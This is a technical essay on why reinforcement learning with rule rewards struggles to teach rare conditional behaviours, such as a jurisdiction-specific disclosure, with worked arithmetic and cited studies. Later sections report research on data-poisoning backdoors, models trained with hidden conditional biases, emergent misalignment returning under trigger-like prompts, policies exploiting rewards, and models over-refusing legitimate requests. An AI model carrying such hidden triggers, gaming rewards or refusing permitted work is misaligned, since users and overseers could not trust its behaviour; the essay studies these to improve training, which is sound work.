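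Far more groups may discourage the disclosure than encourage it. Suppose the policy makes the disclosure in 0.1% of untriggered conversations, and the developer has included "makes no disclosure" in the rubrics for those conversations. About 0.8% of the untriggered groups then contain a disclosure. Over 1,000 steps, about 4,100 groups discourage disclosing, while four encourage it. Until the policy can tell the two kinds of user apart, the updates push it towards never disclosing.

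This signal also weakens as the policy improves. As noted earlier, 90% precision requires a false-trigger rate of about 1 in 95,000. At that rate, only about 43 groups would contain a false trigger over 1,000 training steps, so training would do little to lower the rate further.

### What a learned baseline changes

Since PPO's baseline comes from a separate network, responses that all get the same score can still produce an update. If eight responses all omit the disclosure and score 0 while the network predicts 0.0113, each response gets an advantage of −0.0113. Training then makes all eight slightly less likely. But none of them contains the disclosure, so the update can't specifically make the disclosure more likely.

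The update can be larger when the reward has several criteria. Suppose ordinary responses earn 0.8, but responses to triggered prompts earn 0.5 because the disclosure is missing. A network that has seen few triggered prompts will predict 0.8 for them too, so all eight responses get −0.3. The update discourages everything they contain, including the accurate and well-written parts. Once the network learns to predict 0.5, this signal disappears as well.

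Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforce-Ada* that subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. No baseline changes the number of successes, though. In the illustrative run, the policy writes about 410 responses to triggered prompts, and at a rate of 1.13%, between four and five of them contain the disclosure.

A learned baseline does let a developer use a wider variety of prompts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) contrasts baselines that come from responses generated at the same time with persistent estimates built from earlier ones. With a persistent estimate or a network, a developer doesn't need several responses to the same prompt, so the 4,096 responses in each step could go to 4,096 different prompts instead of 512. If the dataset is large enough, the run would then include about 410 different triggered prompts instead of 51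 without generating more responses. The disclosure would still appear only four or five times.

### How often criteria give no signal

*RuACT* measured how common uniform criteria are in practice by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues. Each of the 200 training steps used 64 questions, with eight responses to each. This gave 122,768 observations, each pairing one criterion with the verdicts on all eight responses to its question.

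The team calls a criterion "unreachable" when no response meets it and "saturated" when every response does. Unreachable criteria accounted for 25.19% of the observations and saturated ones for another 35.69%, so only about 39% of the observations could affect the advantages. That share stayed almost the same throughout training, and three-quarters of the groups contained both unreachable and saturated criteria.

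Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, found a similar pattern in models they had not yet trained. Across two models and two datasets, one medical and one of questions about images, 20 to 33% of criteria failed on every response and 17 to 26% passed on every response. Human-assigned weights helped little, since about half of the highest-weighted criteria gave no signal.

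These criteria differ from conditional rules because each belongs to a particular question (one requires the response to name the inheritance pattern of the patient's disease, for example), so every question has criteria that apply to it. The figures therefore reflect the shortage of successful responses but not the shortage of prompts that trigger a rule. At the illustrative rate, a run as small as the one in *RuACT* would contain only about one triggered prompt on average, and 28% of such runs would contain none. The arithmetic of the rollout group still applies, because it is the same for any criterion once a prompt triggers it.

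The team then tested whether the model could meet the unreachable criteria at all. They sampled new responses for 100 criteria that the untrained model had failed in all eight earlier responses. The model met the criteria 1.13% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 3.38% with generic instructions, and 91.25% when the prompt included the criterion. The generic instructions weren't matched in length. The 1.13% is a rough estimate, since it would be only nine successes if the model wrote eight responses per criterion.

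A disclosure probably resembles these criteria, because almost any chatbot can write one when told to. But a model that is told to disclose doesn't have to recognise when a disclosure is needed. Without the instruction, it may miss the local tax form that should have prompted one.

Sampling more responses recovered far fewer criteria than prompting did. The model met 17% of the initially unreachable criteria at least once in 32 responses, and 21% in 64. If every criterion had the same 1.13% chance per response, these figures would have been about 30% and 52%, so the success rates must vary widely between criteria. The table compares the measurements with an invented mixture that has the same average, in which the model never meets four-fifths of the criteria and meets each of the rest in 5.65% of responses.

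| Responses sampled | Expected if all succeed at 1.13% | Expected from the mixture | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.7% | 7.4% | not reported |
| 32 | 30% | 17% | 17% |
| 64 | 52% | 20% | 21% |

Many other mixtures would also fit, but this one shows how uneven rates could affect training on a rare rule. About four of the 51 triggered groups would still contain a disclosure, all from the ten or so prompts where the policy already disclosed occasionally. These may be the conversations in which the user names the jurisdiction outright. The policy would improve on these easier cases and receive no direct signal from the rest.

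### Moving weight and sampling effort

Tyagi and colleagues propose a method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current policy's responses differ. After each pass through the data, it computes a target factor for each criterion of each prompt:

$$\hat{\alpha}_j = \text{clip}\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{s_j}{\bar{s}},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\right)$$

$s_j$ is the standard deviation of the grader's verdicts on the criterion, with a small constant added, and $\bar{s}$ is the weighted average of $s_j$ over the criteria in the same category, such as accuracy or style. The clip keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor that multiplies the human weight starts at 1 and moves a fifth of the way towards its target after each pass. The method keeps each category's total weight fixed.

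On the hard part of HealthBench, POW3R raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 28.0 to 32.7, compared with 29.6 for training with fixed weights. It had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons across models and measures, and in one setting fixed weights took 2.5 to 4 times as many steps to reach the same scores. On the share of HealthBench prompts with a perfect score, POW3R was slightly behind other methods on two of three models. That measure matters more for a mandatory disclosure, since a model can have a high average score and still leave out a required item. In a later comparison by other researchers, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.9 points.

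POW3R partly addresses the shortage of successful responses, but not the shortage of triggered prompts. It makes better use of groups that contain both successes and failures, but it can't create a success. If no response makes the disclosure, the criterion's factor gradually falls towards 0.67, so when the first success does occur, it counts for slightly less than it would have with fixed weights. The factors also have no effect until a prompt is repeated, so a single pass over 512,000 different prompts would gain nothing from them.

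*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts and discarding every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong until the batch is full. When the team added this as the last of several changes, their model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50.

If half of all groups are uniform, dynamic sampling draws twice as many prompts per step, so the run would include about 102 triggered prompts instead of 51. This eases the shortage of triggered prompts somewhat, but only by generating more responses, and it doesn't address the shortage of successful responses. When the disclosure is the only criterion, dynamic sampling discards the more than nine in ten triggered groups that contain no disclosure. When other criteria vary, such groups stay in the batch, but the disclosure score still cancels out of the advantages. Xiong and colleagues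 object that a policy never learns to solve hard prompts if the system keeps discarding them.

GRPO with dynamic sampling still achieves good average scores. In *RuACT*'s tests, it averaged 47.78 on two medical benchmarks, compared with 45.59 for GRPO alone and 48.23 for the paper's own method, which is designed to recover unreachable criteria. Average scores therefore don't reliably indicate whether a policy has learned a behaviour it never showed before.

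Xiong and colleagues would instead draw more samples for the hard prompts. One version of their method keeps generating responses to a prompt until it has collected a set number of successes. At a uniform success rate of 1.13%, the first success would take 88 responses on average. Doing this for every prompt in a dataset would take a lot of compute, but a rare rule has few triggered prompts. Getting one success on each of the 51 in the example would take about 4,500 responses, roughly 0.1% of the 4.1 million that the whole run generates. The developer only needs labels showing which prompts are triggered.

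How well this works depends on why the failures occur. Xiong and colleagues argue that groups without a success mostly result from taking too few samples. In their mathematics data, a small model answered 26.5% of problems correctly with one attempt and 81.3% with at least one of 256 attempts. More attempts helped much less with the medical criteria, four-fifths of which were still unmet after 64. A disclosure could resemble either case. A chatbot that already mentions local law occasionally may produce the disclosure by chance, while one that never does could fail in hundreds of samples.

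*Learning from Hard Prompts* refines dynamic sampling by increasing the advantage of rare correct responses on hard prompts. This would give each of the four successful groups in the example more weight, but it can't help with the other 47.

### Putting the criterion in the prompt

Since the policy usually meets a criterion when the prompt states it, developers can use the criterion as a hint during training and then remove it. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RuscaRL. In each rollout group, the policy writes the first response with the full rubric in the prompt, the last with none of it, and those in between with a decreasing share. Mixing responses written with and without hints creates the contrast that GRPO needs. The update then treats each response as an answer to the plain prompt, so the policy learns to meet the criteria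 without the hint.

The hints fade out during training, and in the best setting they disappear rather suddenly, about a fifth of the way through. On 500 HealthBench conversations, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4 before training, 52.0 after GRPO with rubric rewards and 56.4 with RuscaRL. A baseline that kept the entire rubric in every prompt throughout training scored 36.8. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy comes to depend on hints that stay too long.

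RuscaRL's advantage was smaller when another team tested it using their own implementation and a different model, Qwen3-4B. In *RuACT*, RuscaRL averaged 56.79 across four benchmarks, compared with 56.52 for GRPO, and scored slightly lower than GRPO on HealthBench.

RuscaRL addresses the shortage of successful responses by adding hints to some prompts. If half of the eight responses to a triggered prompt were generated with the disclosure rule as a hint, and the hint worked as well as it did for the medical criteria, almost every triggered group would contain both disclosures and omissions. But the policy's gains would still be limited, because triggered prompts are rare and only about ten of the 51 arrive in the first fifth of the run, before the hints disappear. A developer with a rare rule would do better to fade the hint according to how many triggered prompts the policy has trained on.

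The method in *RuACT* also uses hints, but only for criteria that every ordinary response failed. In its teacher step, it adds up to three of these criteria, highest weight first, to the prompt of a temporarily frozen copy of the policy, called the teacher. The teacher writes one response with the hint, and the method continues only if that response earns a higher total reward than each of the eight ordinary ones. This check guards against hints that improve one criterion at the expense of others.

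If the teacher passes, the method takes the best ordinary response and goes through it token by token. At each position $t$, the teacher, which sees the hint, gives probabilities $q_t$ for the next token, and the policy, which doesn't, gives probabilities $p_t$. An additional training loss pulls the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

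where $M$ is the set of positions and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions are apart. Suppose an ordinary response reaches the end of its answer without a disclosure. At that point the teacher might give a probability of 60% to the word that would start one, where the policy gives 1%. The loss raises the policy's probability even though no response in the ordinary group contains the disclosure.

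The method handles saturated criteria differently, in what the team calls the critic step. A language model breaks each one into narrower criteria, and the method keeps those on which the current responses differ. The original criterion and its narrower versions share the original weight. For "makes the disclosure", the model could add a criterion about whether the wording is clear. The step is less useful for "makes no disclosure" on untriggered prompts, because responses that don't mention the subject have no finer qualities to compare.

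The researchers followed 931 unreachable criteria from 331 training questions. They counted a criterion as recovered if at least one of eight responses met it without a hint. After 200 steps, GRPO alone had recovered 35.02%, the teacher step 38.78% and the full method 42.86%. On average, the full method helped more with criteria that the untrained model could meet with a hint than with the others.

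One success in eight is a weak standard for a legal requirement, since a policy can meet it while omitting the disclosure most of the time. The 931 criteria also came from training questions. On 21,500 question-criterion pairs from the test set, the share that all eight responses failed was 1.93 percentage points lower with the full method than with GRPO. The team used one random seed, so the smaller differences could partly be due to chance.

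For the disclosure, the teacher step would address the shortage of successful responses. During full training, the guided response beat all the ordinary ones in 44.86% of 10,780 checks. If the same share held in the illustrative run, about 21 of the 47 triggered groups without a disclosure would gain a useful signal, in addition to the four that already had one. But the teacher can give this signal only on triggered prompts, and there would still be only 51 of those among 512,000.

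## Adding triggered examples to the training mix

The usual remedy is to collect or write more triggered prompts and give them a larger share of the training mix. In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, raising that share from 1 in 10,000 to 5% increases the number of prompts that call for the disclosure from about 51 to about 25,600 in a run of 512,000. If the policy still makes the disclosure in 1.13% of its responses to these prompts, the number of rollout groups that contain a success rises from about four to about 2,200. Developers often also add demonstrations, so that the policy already shows the behaviour sometimes when reinforcement learning starts.

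### Finding and writing triggered prompts

Collecting real examples is slow when the trigger is rare. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per category were enough to fit the weights of their reward. At the illustrative rate, a developer would have to search about three million conversations to find 300 that call for the disclosure. Training the policy would probably take more examples than fitting the reward's twenty or so weights.

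Experts can write the prompts instead. Mehta and colleagues had specialists write 1,000 training prompts from scratch, some with requirements that apply only under certain conditions. A second expert reviewed each prompt, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Producing 25,600 prompts this way would be expensive, so a developer who wants that many will probably have a language model write them.

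Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, added triggered examples for a different conditional behaviour, answering "I don't know" when a mathematics problem cannot be solved. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make solvable competition problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a key number or making it vague. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. Many of GPT-4o's faulty rewrites were still solvable. Training on these mislabelled prompts would teach the policy to give up on questions it could answer.

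Synthetic prompts can also refer to things that don't exist. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to narrow vague questions so that the answers would be easier to grade. The model turned a question about safe testosterone levels into one about the upper limit in a particular medical guideline, and the responses failed all six criteria in the resulting rubric. When the model instead built a scenario around points taken from reference answers, 10 of 13 criteria separated good responses from bad ones. A generator that writes messages from residents of one jurisdiction could similarly invent a local tax form. The grader would still reward the disclosure correctly, but the policy would learn a cue that no real user will mention.

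Zhang and colleagues also kept only the prompts on which the starting policy passed 20 to 50% of the time. Without this filter, the model's score on ArenaHard, a test built from difficult user requests, fell from 76.5 to 69.7. The same filter would discard nearly every triggered prompt for the disclosure, because a policy that succeeds 1.13% of the time is far below the 20% minimum. The developer would first have to raise the success rate with demonstrations or hints like those in *RuACT*.

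### More soft refusals in OpenAI's experiments

Mu and colleagues had a milder shortage. Of their 5,871 automatically labelled training prompts, 479 called for a soft refusal, and the trained model's soft-refusal style was poor. When they raised the number of soft-refusal prompts in training to about the number of comply prompts, the style improved, and they saw no harm to other safety behaviour.

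The paper's text describes the original number of soft-refusal prompts as about a quarter of the comply prompts, but the counts in its table give 17% by the automatic labels and 19% by the human ones. Matching the comply prompts therefore meant raising this ratio five- or sixfold. With so few soft-refusal prompts available, a developer could do this only by repeating each one several times or leaving out most of the comply prompts.

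They also varied how many of the safety prompts the policy saw during reinforcement learning. Using more of them improved safety and slightly increased refusals of legitimate requests, but refusal style improved the most. This is probably because the helpfulness-only model already declined some unsafe requests, but its medium-sized version never produced the ideal hard refusal, so the style had to come entirely from safety training. A disclosure that only one jurisdiction requires would also have to come entirely from training on that rule, since nothing else in training rewards it.

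These results support adding triggered prompts, but soft refusals made up 8% of the safety prompts before the change. The disclosure would start from 0.01%, so reaching a similar share would require a much larger change to the mix.

### Demonstrations and the reward that follows them

Before reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues trained the policy to reproduce demonstrations word by word. For each safety prompt, the demonstration was the ideal response among the four they had generated to fit the reward. They then ran versions without the demonstrations and without the rule reward. The table shows how often the medium-sized model gave a hard refusal in the ideal style.

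| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, then rule reward | 56.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule reward without demonstrations | 0.0% | 61.7% |
| Demonstrations, then no rule reward | 56.2% | 0.0% |

The third version kept the demonstrations but used only the helpfulness reward model during reinforcement learning, and the policy lost the style completely. That reward model doesn't by itself separate good refusals from poor ones. When a user asked how to build a bomb, a large model trained on helpfulness alone responded with an apology, a statement that its role was to provide safe information, and an offer to help with something else. The team marked this as a bad, judgemental refusal. If the helpfulness reward model scores such answers at least as highly as the demonstrated ones, reinforcement learning will gradually replace the demonstrated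 style.

Other versions of the model showed the same pattern. One that the team trained on outdated safety data never used the ideal style after reinforcement learning without the rule reward, but used it 75.2% of the time when they added the reward. The automated checks that produced these percentages use the same propositions as the reward, so they may overstate the scores of models trained on it. But this can't explain the fall from 56.2% to zero, because the same checks produced both figures. In the table of these results, the headings for over-refusal and unsafe content appear to be swapped, since the numbers under them contradict the text, but the refusal-style column is unaffected.

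Shi and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained models on solvable problems and rewarded only correct answers. The models learned to guess because training never rewarded "I don't know". On one set of unsolvable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

A developer who teaches the disclosure through demonstrations therefore has to keep rewarding it in every later stage. If a later stage rewards brevity on ordinary prompts, nearly all of its updates would favour leaving out extra sentences. At the illustrative rate, training could reinforce the disclosure on only one prompt in 10,000.

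In the second row of the table, the policy started at 0.0% without demonstrations and still reached 61.7%, even though the previous section showed that reinforcement learning can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears. The rule reward combined about twenty features, so the policy could probably be rewarded for one improvement at a time, such as adding an apology or dropping a lecture. A disclosure judged by a single yes-or-no criterion has no such intermediate steps, so demonstrations matter more for it. Mu and colleagues also report that the version without demonstrations refused more legitimate requests.

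More demonstrations are not always better. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained models to reason about whether a request is safe, and a light round of demonstrations led to a better balance between safety and refusal than a heavy one. The lightly trained model was less accurate at first, but it gave reinforcement learning more varied responses to choose between. For the disclosure, responses would vary most if the success rate after the demonstrations were 50%. More than 99% of triggered groups of eight would then contain both disclosures and omissions, compared with only about 8% at a success rate of 99%.

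### How a larger share changes the odds

When 1 in 10,000 conversations is triggered, the odds of a trigger are 1 to 9,999. In a training mix with 5% triggered prompts, the odds are 1 to 19, about 526 times as high. The policy can learn how common the trigger is only from the training mix, so it learns to respond to uncertain cues as if the training odds applied everywhere.

The table applies Bayes' rule, as before, to cues with different likelihood ratios.

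| Likelihood ratio of the cue | Chance that the rule applies, in the training mix | Chance that the rule applies, in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 91% | 2% |
| 9,999 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.998% | 99% |

If a correct disclosure gains as much reward as a wrong one loses, the policy should disclose when the rule is more likely to apply than not. Training on the 5% mix teaches it to disclose for any cue with a likelihood ratio above 19, but in deployment the ratio would have to exceed 9,999 to justify disclosure. The policy therefore discloses too often in deployment on cues with ratios between 19 and 9,999, though it handles an unmistakable cue correctly in both settings.

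Suppose the dialect word from the earlier example appears in 20% of triggered conversations and 0.1% of the others. Among a million prompts from the training mix, the word appears in 10,000 triggered conversations and 950 untriggered ones, so if a policy discloses whenever the word appears, 91% of its disclosures are correct. Among a million real conversations, the word appears in 20 triggered ones and about 1,000 untriggered ones, so only 2% of the same policy's disclosures are correct, and this drop doesn't show up in its training scores.

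### Importance weights

A developer can correct the odds by weighting each training prompt according to how common its kind is in deployment. If $p$ is the trigger rate in deployment and $p'$ is the share of triggered prompts in training, the weights are

$$w_{\text{triggered}} = \frac{p}{p'}, \qquad w_{\text{untriggered}} = \frac{1-p}{1-p'}$$

In the example, the weights are 0.002 for triggered prompts and about 1.05 for untriggered ones, so one untriggered prompt counts as much as 526 triggered ones. These weights make the average update the same as under the natural mix.

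But this also removes most of the benefit of adding the prompts. The 25,600 triggered prompts together now carry only as much weight as the original 51, so the push towards disclosing is as weak as before, and a policy that rarely discloses will learn slowly. The policy does see a far greater variety of cues, and the sampling error in the prompts' combined influence falls from about 14% of that influence to 0.6%.

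Unequal weights can also make the updates noisier. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 512,000 weighted prompts in the 5% mix give an effective sample size of about 486,000 equally weighted prompts, a loss of only 5%. The loss is much larger if the developer keeps the natural mix and counts each of its 51 triggered prompts 500 times to imitate a 5% share, which reduces the effective sample size to about 20,000. Most batches of 512 prompts then contain no triggered conversation, and in a batch with one, that conversation carries about half of the total weight. Adding varied triggered prompts is therefore better than multiplying the weight of a few.

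One compromise is to start with the unweighted 5% mix, so that the policy learns to make the disclosure at all, and later give untriggered prompts more weight. Counting each untriggered prompt 50 times as much as a triggered one would raise the likelihood ratio needed for disclosure from 19 to 950. Under GRPO, the developer has to apply the weights to the advantages, because normalizing rewards within each group would cancel weights applied to the rewards.

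Another reason for caution is that weighting examples may have little lasting effect on neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weights between 256:1 and 1:256 on several kinds of network. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data most of them made no detectable difference. The ratio in the disclosure example, 526:1, is outside the range tested. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments on artificial data and small images, and its results were consistent with those of the 2018 paper.

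*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) offers a theoretical explanation for why this happens once a network can separate the classes in its training data. Roughly, importance weights affect which examples a network gets right when it can't get them all right, so they lose their effect when it can. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restores part of the effect, but the amount restored depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights.

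These results come from classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they may not fully apply to a policy trained with rule rewards. Memorisation could still cause a similar problem. If the run repeats the same prompts, the policy can learn which conversations earn the disclosure reward. It then no longer has to treat the dialect word as uncertain evidence, and the weights can't make it cautious about the word in a new conversation.

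### Near-miss prompts

Near-miss prompts correct the odds only where the policy is likely to make mistakes. For the disclosure rule, they could come from a tourist, a student writing about the jurisdiction's tax law, or someone who grew up there but has moved away. Their rubrics require the response to omit the disclosure.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a simple recipe for building models with conditional behaviours, which it used to test detection methods. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, another 5% were near-misses with ordinary answers, and the remaining 90% were general instructions. The table applies this mix to the dialect word, on the assumption that the word appears in 20% of the near-misses, the same share as in the triggered prompts.

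| Conversations | Share of those with the dialect word in which the rule applies |
|---|---|
| Training mix with 5% triggered and 95% ordinary prompts | 91% |
| Training mix with 5% triggered, 5% near-miss and 90% ordinary prompts | 48% |
| Deployment | 2% |

With the near-misses added, the rule applies to just under half of the training prompts that contain the word, so a policy that discloses when the rule probably applies would no longer respond to the word alone. The margin is narrow, and with a reward that tolerates false triggers the policy would still disclose too often. Matching the share in deployment would take about 50 near-misses with the word for every triggered prompt that contains it. A developer can do this more easily for a few important cues than for the whole mix.

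If every tourist in the training data writes "I'm only visiting", the policy may learn to disclose unless it sees a phrase like that. Real tourists often don't mention that they are visiting, so the policy would still disclose to them. The near-misses should therefore include conversations where the cue is ambiguous but the developer knows from another source that the rule doesn't apply.

Research on excessive refusals suggests that near-misses, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, work better than general harmless prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method that extracts the harmless parts of harmful training prompts and writes new, legitimate requests around them. Models trained with a general instruction dataset still refused many legitimate requests. Training with the matched prompts reduced these refusals more, even with far fewer examples.

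*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) used legitimate requests that resemble attempts to get around a model's safety rules, for example because they involve role-play or a hypothetical scenario. Training on harmful prompts alone led two models to refuse more than 78% of these requests. Adding an equal number of these legitimate requests to the training data lowered the rate to 30–66%, but made the models slightly less resistant to attacks. Even 30% would be a very high false-trigger rate for a rule that rarely applies.

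Some evidence also comes from reinforcement learning. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* reports that training on harmful prompts alone led the policy to exploit the reward, while adding ambiguous prompts made it refuse less often without making it less safe.

Another way to use near-misses is to penalise any change in the model's behaviour on them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains a model to imitate the desired response when the true trigger is present. When the trigger is wrong or missing, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model being trained and its original version. Each of the three kinds of prompt has its own weight. The divergence compares probabilities at each word, so it gives a signal even if the model never writes an unwanted disclosure during training. However, the penalty can't make the model more precise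 than the original. If the original disclosed wrongly in 0.1% of conversations, the penalty would tend to preserve that rate.

### Experiments that vary the share

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how often a trigger occurs during training with rule rewards and measured both adherence and the false-trigger rate. The closest evidence comes from experiments with simpler rewards and from training on example responses.

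Shi and colleagues used PPO with a reward that a program could compute. The model earned 1 for the right answer to a solvable problem, 1 for answering "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 for anything else. They replaced 0, 1, 10, 30 or 50% of about 40,000 training problems with unsolvable versions. The table gives approximate results for three models, averaged over several test sets.

| Model | Declined at 1% unsolvable | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% |
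|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | below 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 90% | 95% |

A share of 1%, or about 400 problems, had almost no effect on any of the three models. The share needed varied widely between them, and the smallest needed 30%. The disclosure might need a larger share, because Shi and colleagues ended every question with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Their prompt therefore described the behaviour, and the policy only had to learn when to use it.

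The experiment doesn't show the false-trigger rate, which is how often the models declined solvable problems. Accuracy on those problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B as the unsolvable share rose from zero to one half, and stayed between 50 and 53% for the instruction-tuned version. These figures don't give the false-trigger rate because a model could say "I don't know" to every solvable problem it would otherwise get wrong without changing its accuracy.

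*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts, but its five models were trained on example responses without a reward. When all the examples were refusals, three of the models refused over 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps. The researchers then mixed in helpful answers. With 30% refusals in the mix, ALLaM, one of the models, refused 94.7% of harmful prompts and 28.1% of harmless ones. With 5%, it refused 92.4% and 17.7%. Another model, Fanar, refused only 8.6% of harmless prompts with the 5% mix, but its refusals of harmful ones fell to 79.0%. The best share of refusals depended on the model, and the researchers warn against applying their curves to other models.

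If 1 in 10,000 prompts were harmful, only about 1 in 1,900 refusals would be warranted at ALLaM's refusal rates with the 5% mix. The true share would be higher if the harmless test prompts were harder than ordinary ones.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, use a cleaner test for conditional behaviour. They train medical models to show a bias, such as choosing a particular diagnosis for women, and test them on pairs of question sets that differ only in whether the relevant patient detail appears. They can therefore measure both adherence and false triggers, but they do not vary the share of triggered examples.

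Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker hides a conditional behaviour in a model's training data, suggests that the number of triggered examples can matter more than their share. One test in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) varied the share between 0.1% and 5%. Models trained on the same number of triggered examples showed the behaviour about equally often, whatever the share, and rarely showed it when the trigger was absent or replaced with a similar one.

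If this held for the disclosure, a developer could add a fixed number of examples to a large, mostly ordinary mix and shift the odds much less. There are two reasons to doubt it. The models learned by predicting text, so each example taught them the behaviour directly, whereas a policy trained with rule rewards has to produce the disclosure before it can learn from it. The trigger was also a distinctive string of text, which is strong enough evidence that the behaviour is called for at almost any starting odds, while a dialect word or a local tax form is not.

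## Whether the trained rule carries over to triggers not seen in training

A developer who adds thousands of triggered prompts to the training set still covers only some of the forms a trigger can take. Users will send others, and whether the policy applies the rule correctly then depends on how they differ from the forms in training.

### New wording, new cases and new duties

Sometimes a new trigger differs from those in training only in its wording. Suppose the user names a city or a tax form in every triggered training prompt, but a real user mentions a local school exam. The jurisdiction and the disclosure are the same as in training, so the policy only has to recognise another sign of where the user lives.

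If a second jurisdiction passes the same disclosure law, the policy can already write the disclosure but has to start giving it to people in that jurisdiction, who never received it in training.

The duty itself can also be new. For example, a jurisdiction might require chatbots to tell users how long the operator keeps their messages, although no training prompt called for such a notice. California's Senate Bill 1119 introduced a default one-hour limit on children's sessions, which nobody could have inferred from the earlier law's three-hour break reminder.

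Training on other rules can't teach a policy the content of a new duty. Imagine two worlds with identical training prompts, labels and rewards. In the first, jurisdiction D requires the retention notice, and in the second it requires nothing. Identical training produces the same policy in both worlds, so it gives the notice to the same share of D's residents. That share is the policy's adherence in the first world and its false-trigger rate among those residents in the second:

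$$a_{\text{world 1}} = f_{\text{world 2}}$$

If the policy gives the notice to 30% of these users, it omits 70% of the required notices in the world where the notice is required, and gives 30% of the users an unnecessary notice in the world where it isn't. More training on other jurisdictions may change the 30%, but it can't make the policy right in both worlds.

The same problem arises in a new case if the policy has no information about which jurisdictions have passed the law. That information may come from pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of text, or the operator may include it in the prompt. Without it, a policy trained on three jurisdictions with the duty might treat every jurisdiction as having it, or only those three.

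However, a habit of checking for rules can carry over. If training covers many rules and the policy earns its reward each time by looking in the system prompt or searching a database for rules about the user's jurisdiction, it can do the same for a jurisdiction that was not in training. This only works if the system prompt or database contains the new rule.

### Meaning or surface cues

How well a policy handles new wording depends on what it learned to respond to in training. If every triggered prompt names a city in the jurisdiction and no other prompt does, a policy that responds to the user's residence gets the same reward as one that responds to the city's name. The two policies behave differently only in deployment, when a resident mentions a school exam but no city, or a tourist mentions the city.

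Some evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without a warning, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Developers can make these answers disappear from ordinary tests, for instance by mixing in harmless training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the harmful answers often came back when a prompt resembled the original training data.

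In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were harmful. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of the model's answers to general questions were harmful, compared with less than 0.4% without that prompt. The harmful behaviour depended on the topic in the first experiment and on the format in the second.

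Prompts that meant the opposite of the training prompt could also bring a behaviour back. The team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. They also identified as him at substantial rates when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The rates varied greatly between training runs, and in a separate experiment with a different training prompt, only very similar prompts brought the behaviour back.

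These models learned from answers that other models or people had written. Rule rewards instead train a model on its own responses (on-policy training). To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues used a system prompt asking GPT-4.1 for wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. When they tested it with the same system prompt, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were harmful, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. With a prompt asking for right answers, the model trained on its own answers gave no harmful ones. On-policy training tied the behaviour more closely to the exact prompt. It also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 in a similar experiment, but not Qwen3-32B.

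Training on written reasoning may also help. With the training prompt in place, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave harmful answers 18.4% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 3.1% of the time when the training data included that model's reasoning. When the other model reasoned before answering but the researchers deleted its reasoning before training, the rate was 6.3%, so about 12 of the 15 percentage points of improvement occurred without training on the reasoning itself.

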